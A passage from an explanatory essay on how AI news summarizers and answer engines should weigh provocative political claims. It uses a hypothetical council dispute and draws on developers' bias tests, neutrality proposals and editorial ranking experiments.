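boyd also describes a legal argument that is especially useful for AI. In a 1932 case about tobacco advertising, the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis argued that Utah could restrict billboards more than magazines. People choose whether to open a magazine, but they have to look away to avoid a billboard. Neither Brandeis nor boyd was discussing AI, so what follows is an extension of their reasoning, not a finding.

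An AI-written phone alert reaches people who didn't ask about its subject. If it repeats Hale's accusation that Ortiz billed the city for a holiday, it spreads the accusation to people who had never heard it. They lose little if the alert leaves it out, because the expense records contradict it.

Someone who types "Did Ortiz charge a holiday to the city?" has already heard the accusation, so leaving it out of the summary can't protect them from it. The omission would also hide the records that answer the question, and the reader might then turn to pages published by Hale's supporters.

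The concern behind boyd's argument is a reason to keep a manipulator's slogan out of a headline, but it is also a reason to discuss the slogan when a reader asks about it. People will look up the phrase in answer engines, among other places. If an answer engine refuses to answer, the data void remains. If it explains where the phrase came from and what the evidence shows, it can help fill the void.

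Many requests fall between an alert and a direct question. A reader who asks "What happened at Tuesday's council meeting?" is asking for news but not specifically about the insult, so the engine has to judge the insult's importance as an editor would. A reader who clicks a browser button to summarize an article has already chosen the article. If it is about the insult, a summary that left the insult out would be misleading.

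Some details are unsafe to provide even when a reader asks for them. People at risk of suicide may be especially likely to ask about methods, so the case for withholding those details is stronger than the case for withholding an accusation about expenses.

### One editor for many readers

AI removes much of the difficulty of coordinating an omission across news outlets. Suppose each of ten newspapers has a 90% chance of leaving out a slogan, independently of the others. The chance that all ten leave it out is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A company that uses AI to summarize all ten could leave the slogan out for all its users with a single instruction, if the model followed it reliably.

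Any mistake made under the same instruction would be just as widespread. Three of Portland's newspapers stayed quiet, but readers there also had the *Telegram*. Someone who gets all their news from one assistant may have no such alternative and may not notice what it leaves out. Competing assistants provide some protection, but less if their models rank information similarly.

AI companies also differ from newspaper editors, who work in a profession with public codes and whose names readers can usually find. An AI company may serve readers in many countries and do business with governments that appear in its summaries. It would need a strong reason to withhold a politician's statement, and outsiders would need a way to find out that it had.

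The press has also usually covered a story before a summarizer processes it. Once there are six articles about Hale's insult, the story has spread beyond the council chamber and passes Phillips's first test, so leaving it out would mostly just reduce further attention. Caution matters more when an answer engine gives an accusation from an obscure site its first large audience. An editor may also not have checked the claim.

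### Between repeating and leaving out

A summarizer has several options besides repeating a provocative claim or omitting it. Suppose Councillor Hale posts that people protesting the library cuts are "rent-a-readers", paid to fill the public seats. Hale offers no evidence, and none of the other ten councillors supports the claim.

| Choice | What the summary would contain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
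| Repeat | Hale called the protesters "rent-a-readers". | Spreads the slogan without the facts |
| Omit | Nothing about the claim | Hides how a councillor treats residents |
| Paraphrase | Hale claimed, without evidence, that the protesters were paid. | Could make harsher language sound reasonable |
| Lead with the facts | Forty library users protested against the cuts. Hale claimed they were paid but offered no evidence. | Still spreads the accusation |
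| State its support | Hale, alone among the eleven councillors, claimed the protesters were paid. | Requires reliable information about support |

The paraphrase follows boyd's advice about "incel". Readers learn what Hale alleged but don't get a catchy phrase to search for or repeat. The paraphrase works only if it keeps the substance of the accusation. When the exact words are newsworthy, as when a politician uses a racial slur or threatens violence, a short quotation may be more honest. If a reader asks about "rent-a-readers" by name, the answer should address the phrase.

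Leading with the facts puts the protesters in the first sentence and makes the accusation part of a story about the cuts. Phillips similarly advises putting people harmed by harassment ahead of their attackers and not giving the attackers equal space to justify themselves.

Publicity can make a view seem more widely held than it is, and stating how many people hold it can correct that impression. Phillips asks reporters covering an online attack to say how many people appear to have taken part, and how they know, instead of attributing it to "trolls." A report on Terry Jones that mentions his church of no more than fifty people gives readers a much better sense of his following than one that calls him a Christian leader.

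Such numbers are easy to get for a council vote but much harder for public opinion. A summary based on six articles about "rent-a-readers" might imply that many people believe the claim, when six reporters had covered the same post. Without a vote, a poll or a credible count, it would be better to name Hale as the source and leave out how many people agree.

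## What rules do developers and editors set, and which remedies work?

An AI company can change what all its users read with one instruction, so its rules about balance matter at least as much as a newspaper's code of ethics. OpenAI publishes its rules for model behavior in the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to describe the significant views on a disputed topic fairly, give the strongest arguments for each, and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support".

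That is close to the BBC's "due weight". OpenAI also lists selective emphasis and omission among the ways a model could improperly steer a user. One of its examples of a bad answer could pass a sentence-by-sentence accuracy check. It describes Tiananmen Square as the place where Mao Zedong's government declared the People's Republic and later held parades, but doesn't mention the 1989 massacre.

However, the rule is about views, and much of the news is about what people did. Hale's insult is a well-documented event, not a position on the library cuts that needs its fair share of space. A model could follow the rule perfectly when describing the budget arguments and still have to decide whether to give Hale one sentence or three.

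How widely a claim is accepted can also conflict with the evidence for it. Suppose 40% of residents believe Hale's accusation about Ortiz's holiday, but the expense records contradict it. A summarizer that allocated space by acceptance would give the accusation 40%, while one that followed the evidence would give it just enough to explain what is wrong with it. OpenAI tells models to emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual questions, so evidence should take priority here. Evidence helps less with questions of values, such as whether library hours matter more than a deficit.

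Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can change these defaults. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT itself, where outside customization must not cause omissions that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. People who read summaries in another company's news app have less assurance against such omissions.

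In August 2026, OpenAI updated the Spec to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for leading questions like the ones NPR used (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*). In October 2026, it reorganized the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty, human agency and acting with care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). None of these is specifically about coverage. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

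Models don't always follow the Spec, either. When OpenAI tested compliance with all the parts about text, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s.

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on political topics, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Anthropic includes these instructions in the text Claude receives before each conversation in Anthropic's own app. It has also rewarded Claude in training for matching descriptions such as "I try to discuss political topics as objectively and fairly as possible".

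In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution, a document it uses to train Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. A fair-minded character is useful in a summarizer, but fair-minded editors still disagree about how much space to give a dispute.

### How the developers test for bias

OpenAI turned part of the Spec into a test, which it describes in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). Its researchers wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with slants ranging from heated liberal to heated conservative. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The most heated conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 Thinking then scored each model's answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, looking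 for five problems:

- dismissing the user's political view;
- amplifying the slant of the question;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- *asymmetric coverage*, which means emphasizing one perspective or omitting others when several legitimate ones exist and the user hasn't asked for just one;
- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

Asymmetric coverage, the problem closest to salience, was one of the three most common, along with personal opinions and amplified slants. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. The scale is strict, since even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate good behavior didn't score zero.

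Models stayed close to objective on questions worded neutrally or with a mild slant, but showed moderate bias on emotionally worded ones, especially heated liberal ones. A reader who repeats a politician's slogan in a question may therefore get a more lopsided answer than one who asks calmly.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This figure is low partly because most conversations aren't about politics. If one response in 200 were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 2% of the political ones.

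The biggest limitation of OpenAI's test for news is that it excluded web search and the choice of sources. In the Stanford audit of chatbots' answers about BBC stories, most errors arose during search, so a model could score well on OpenAI's test and still send readers to a party newspaper.

Anthropic's test used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair took opposite sides, such as one for an essay defending Republican healthcare policy and one for an essay defending the Democrats'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether both requests got answers with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

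Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed 97% of the time, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. These models are all now more than a year old. Anthropic also found that Opus acknowledged the other side's arguments in 46% of its answers, while Sonnet, Grok and Llama did so in 31% to 35%.

Claude graded its own answers, which could bias the results, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the answers as a check. The two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But models may agree because they share blind spots. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes one difference: GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. The graders differed most about Llama 4, so its low score depends partly on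 which model graded it.

Claude had Anthropic's instructions on political balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no such instructions. This might explain part of GPT-5's lower score, but Gemini scored highest without them.

Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't weight topics by "political salience", meaning their importance in current debate. It gave every pair equal weight in the average, so treating an obscure dispute unfairly would lower a model's score as much as mishandling the main issue of an election.

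Neither test would detect the main imbalance in the council meeting summary. The version that gives 60% of its sentences to the quarrel offers no opinion, refuses nothing and names both participants. A strict grader might object that it includes Moss's warning about the libraries but omits Lind's reason for the cuts. Adding Lind's reason would satisfy that objection even if the insult stayed at the top. Both companies have written rules on how to treat opposing views, but neither the rules nor the tests cover how much attention a person should get for behaving badly.

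### Neutral between which positions?

Suppose the council debates a fine for sleeping in the library. Ortiz wants no fine and Hale wants $100, so $50 looks like the middle. If Hale starts demanding $1,000, the middle moves to $500, although nobody else has changed their mind. A summarizer that gives both sides equal space and the same neutral tone will pass this shift on to its readers, which rewards Hale for becoming more extreme.

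A summarizer could instead weigh the proposals by the evidence that fines work, or by the number of councillors who support each one. Somebody then has to decide which studies are good or whose support counts, and Hale's followers will call the result biased. They may sometimes be right, because people who judge evidence have political views too.

Under the companies' rules, a model must still decide whether a question is open before it can balance the answer. OpenAI's test penalizes uneven coverage only where there are several *legitimate* viewpoints, and Anthropic asks for multiple perspectives only where there is no consensus. This gives a provocateur a reason to make a settled question look contested. If Hale repeats the accusation about the holiday often enough, a model may start to treat Ortiz's expenses as an open question.

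A July 2025 US executive order aimed to keep "woke" AI systems out of government use, but it wasn't clear how companies could comply, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* argues that training makes it impossible to remove political bias entirely, and that no definition of neutrality is widely accepted.

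In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposes defining neutrality as *maximum equal approval*. An answer on a controversial topic should win approval from as many people as possible on each side, and from the same percentage of each. People approve if they think the answer fairly includes their perspective.

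For example, suppose one answer about the library fine satisfies 90% of Hale's supporters and 30% of Ortiz's, and another satisfies 60% of each group. By this standard, the second answer is better than the first, and also better than a vague answer that satisfies only 35% of each group.

This could work well against provocation because ordinary supporters say whether they feel represented, and many may hold milder views than their loudest politician. If most people who want a fine would be happy with $100, an answer can win their approval without featuring the demand for $1,000.

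Maximum equal approval works less well when one side's position depends on a falsehood. An answer that reports Ortiz's expense records might satisfy 85% of Ortiz's supporters but only 20% of Hale's. A vaguer answer that left the records out might satisfy half of each. That standard would favor the vaguer answer, so accuracy has to be a separate requirement. Stray says that accuracy isn't enough on its own either, because people can deceive with true facts.

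Researchers can at least measure whether users approve of an answer. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. With a small change to the prompt, many models gave more neutral answers that more users trusted. But these users were judging the slant of answers they could see, and they would find it much harder to notice that a summary had left out Lind or a local newspaper that the engine never opened.

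An editor could treat tone, truth and space as separate decisions when covering Hale's proposed $1,000 fine. The summary can describe the proposal without sneering, give whatever evidence exists about fines, and limit this to one sentence if no other councillor agrees. Critics can still dispute that limit, but they can check the reason for it against the council's votes.

### Scoring articles on editorial values

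The *Public Service Algorithm* is an attempt to put editors' values into a news feed. Mel and Noir (2025), in *Public Service Algorithm*, developed it for A European Perspective, a project in which European public broadcasters share about 2,000 new stories a day. Editors can't read them all, so a language model scores each one on four criteria that senior editors had drawn up:

- *In-depth analysis*: expert analysis of important events, based on facts.
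- *Diversity*: new voices from communities that the news rarely covers.
- *Cross-border relevance*: a subject that matters to people across Europe.
- *Forward-looking*: constructive approaches to widely shared problems.

The model gets a separate prompt for each criterion and writes its reasons before giving a score, so journalists can check its reasoning. Editors could then set a minimum score that stories must meet to reach readers.

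These criteria omit most of the news values that favor a provocateur, such as conflict, surprise and fame. An article on how the library cuts will affect poorer districts could score well for analysis and diversity, while a report on the word "parasite" would probably score badly on every criterion. By contrast, the prompt in the study by Hagar and colleagues made controversy a reason to rate a story higher.

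To test the system, Mel and Noir invited 30 editors to rate 30 articles, and 27 took part. They compared the editors' average scores with those of eight models. The table shows how many of the editors' top five articles each model also put in its top five.

| Model | Matches with editors' top five | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4 | 0.95 |
| Mistral NeMo | 4 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 0.93 |
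| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 0.91 |
| Command R+ | 2 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 0.81 |
| WizardLM-2 | 2 | 0.66 |
| Mistral Large | 2 | 0.51 |

The last column also takes order into account. If *relᵢ* is the editors' score for the article that the model ranked in place *i*, the model earns

DCG = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

over its top five. An article in first place counts in full, and one in fifth place counts for 39% of its score. Dividing by the total for an ideal ranking gives NDCG, which is 1 for a perfect match.

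The best models did far better than chance. Someone who picked five of the 30 articles at random would match fewer than one of the editors' choices on average, and four or more only about once in 1,100 attempts. (Mel and Noir report a 75% overlap for the best two models, but four out of five is 80%.) These models are old, so current ones might do better.

The editors' average was a fairly stable standard. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.94 for in-depth analysis, 0.89 for cross-border relevance, 0.79 for diversity and 0.75 for being forward-looking. But individual editors disagreed a lot. If 15 editors contributed to each average, a reliability of 0.75 would mean only about 0.17 for a single editor. One editor's scores averaged above 3 on most criteria, while another's averaged only 0.18 for diversity. A feed that follows the average therefore applies a consensus that few of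 the editors would have reached alone.

The models had more trouble scoring diversity, often rating articles lower than the editors did. Mel and Noir suggest that models may miss signs of diversity that the text doesn't state outright. This is a serious weakness in a system meant to include people the news overlooks, because diversity is the only one of the four criteria that concerns who gets to speak.

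The test was small, and the researchers translated every article into English first, which may have removed local nuances. The paper also mistakenly mentions more than 4,000 ratings, but 27 editors rating 30 articles on four criteria could have produced at most 3,240.

Mel and Noir tested whether models agree with editors, but not whether readers end up better informed. They plan to study readers' responses. If developers used clicks to adjust the rankings, they might again reward negative wording, as happened in the Upworthy experiments.

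### What each remedy can change

Selecting better articles affects only part of the process. This table shows which of the four decisions in the council example each remedy could change.

| Remedy | Whether the story reaches the reader | Which articles the system reads | Who and what it includes | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Service Algorithm | Yes | Yes, if it filters the input | No | No |
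| EBU's quality criteria | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source ratings beside the answer | No | No | No | No |
| Licensed access to journalism | No | Yes | Indirectly | No |
| Public data on party positions | No | Yes | Indirectly | No |
| Disclosure of how sources were chosen | No | No | No | No |

The EBU published a toolkit alongside its audit of four answer engines. The audit's criteria cover sourcing, accuracy, context, and the separation of opinion from fact, so a developer who met them all would fix many of the cases where summaries omit speakers and doubts. Meeting the criteria wouldn't necessarily reduce the space a summary gives to a quarrel, because a long account of it could be accurate, well sourced and full of context.

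The BBC's two tests showed improvement, but both came before the toolkit appeared in October 2025, so they aren't evidence that it works. A developer could test whether the criteria help by having journalists grade answers the same model produced with and without them. Such criteria may not work, since the instruction to give equal attention failed in the parliamentary experiments.

### Ratings and labels

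Ratings displayed in a chatbot, like those in NewsGuard's browser extension, appear after the system has made all four decisions. They can show readers that *The Alaska Independent* is a partisan site, which chatbots rarely disclose themselves. But the answer stays the same, and the label may not affect what readers believe.

Users' choices in the AI Search Arena suggest that many people don't check the quality of sources themselves, but those users hadn't seen any quality ratings. A fair test would show readers the same answer with and without ratings, then ask what they believed.

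An answer engine could also use ratings to choose its sources, which would have a much larger effect and give the rating company great influence over who gets attention. Ratings differ even for outlets as large as the Associated Press, and models already favor well-known names. A strict minimum rating could exclude a new, unrated local site that has the only interview with Moss.

Describing a site briefly may be safer than scoring it. A description such as "a site run by a group aligned with the Republicans" gives readers a fact to consider. The engine can still use the site where it is relevant, for example to report what the group claims.

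### Paying for access

Licensing deals could give answer engines access to journalism that publishers now block them from crawling. The British test can't show how much difference a deal makes, because the *Guardian*, which has a deal with OpenAI, was also the news source Gemini cited most. Comparing several publishers before and after they signed deals would give better evidence.

Stanford APARC, like Hall, suggests negotiated access in response to the Japanese election study. This would help with questions where the models can access only party sources. It probably wouldn't remove the strongest models' preference for the Communist Party, which mostly persisted without web search.

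Deals may also increase concentration. An AI company can more easily negotiate with one national publisher than with hundreds of local ones, and it has a reason to use the content it has paid for. People who appear mainly in local news would then gain little. Collective licenses that cover many small publishers would avoid some of this, if the engines opened their pages.

APARC also recommends that election commissions publish every party's positions in a comparable, machine-readable form. This would help small parties whose policies get little coverage, and engines would no longer have to rely on a party's own newspaper for the basic facts. Voters would still need journalists to examine whether a policy would work, because a commission can't easily decide that. Nobody has tested the proposal yet. Judging by the American Senate races, some models would use a commission's site much more than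 others.

APARC also quotes Hall on a second problem, which better sources wouldn't solve. Somebody has to decide how an AI system should turn a voter's values into advice. If six parties support a lower food tax, a model with complete information about all six would still need a rule for choosing which one to name.

### Showing how the sources were chosen

A list of links shows only what an answer engine cited. Fuller disclosure would include the searches it ran, the pages those searches returned, the pages it opened and the ones it used. An auditor could then tell whether Moss was missing because no search found the interview, because the engine didn't open it, or because the model left it out. This would also help settle disputes like the one over Yahoo 100, where critics know which stories appear but not which ones the system rejected.

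Companies could disclose this now for many answers, since the systems already produce search logs. But some appear to trim the logs before outsiders see them, and publishers may object to releasing material they have licensed. Complete logs would also help people who want to manipulate the results. A company could reduce that risk by giving independent researchers full access and everyone else a shorter account.

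Models' stated priorities and their warnings about outlets have been poor guides to what the models keep and cite, so having a model explain its choices isn't enough. Likewise, the reasons that models write in the Public Service Algorithm can help an editor find an odd score, but they may not be what produced the score.

Most readers would find one line more useful than a log. An answer about the council meeting might end with "This summary uses three articles, all about the insult. The search also found four about the budget." The insult would still dominate the summary, but the reader would know they could ask about the budget.
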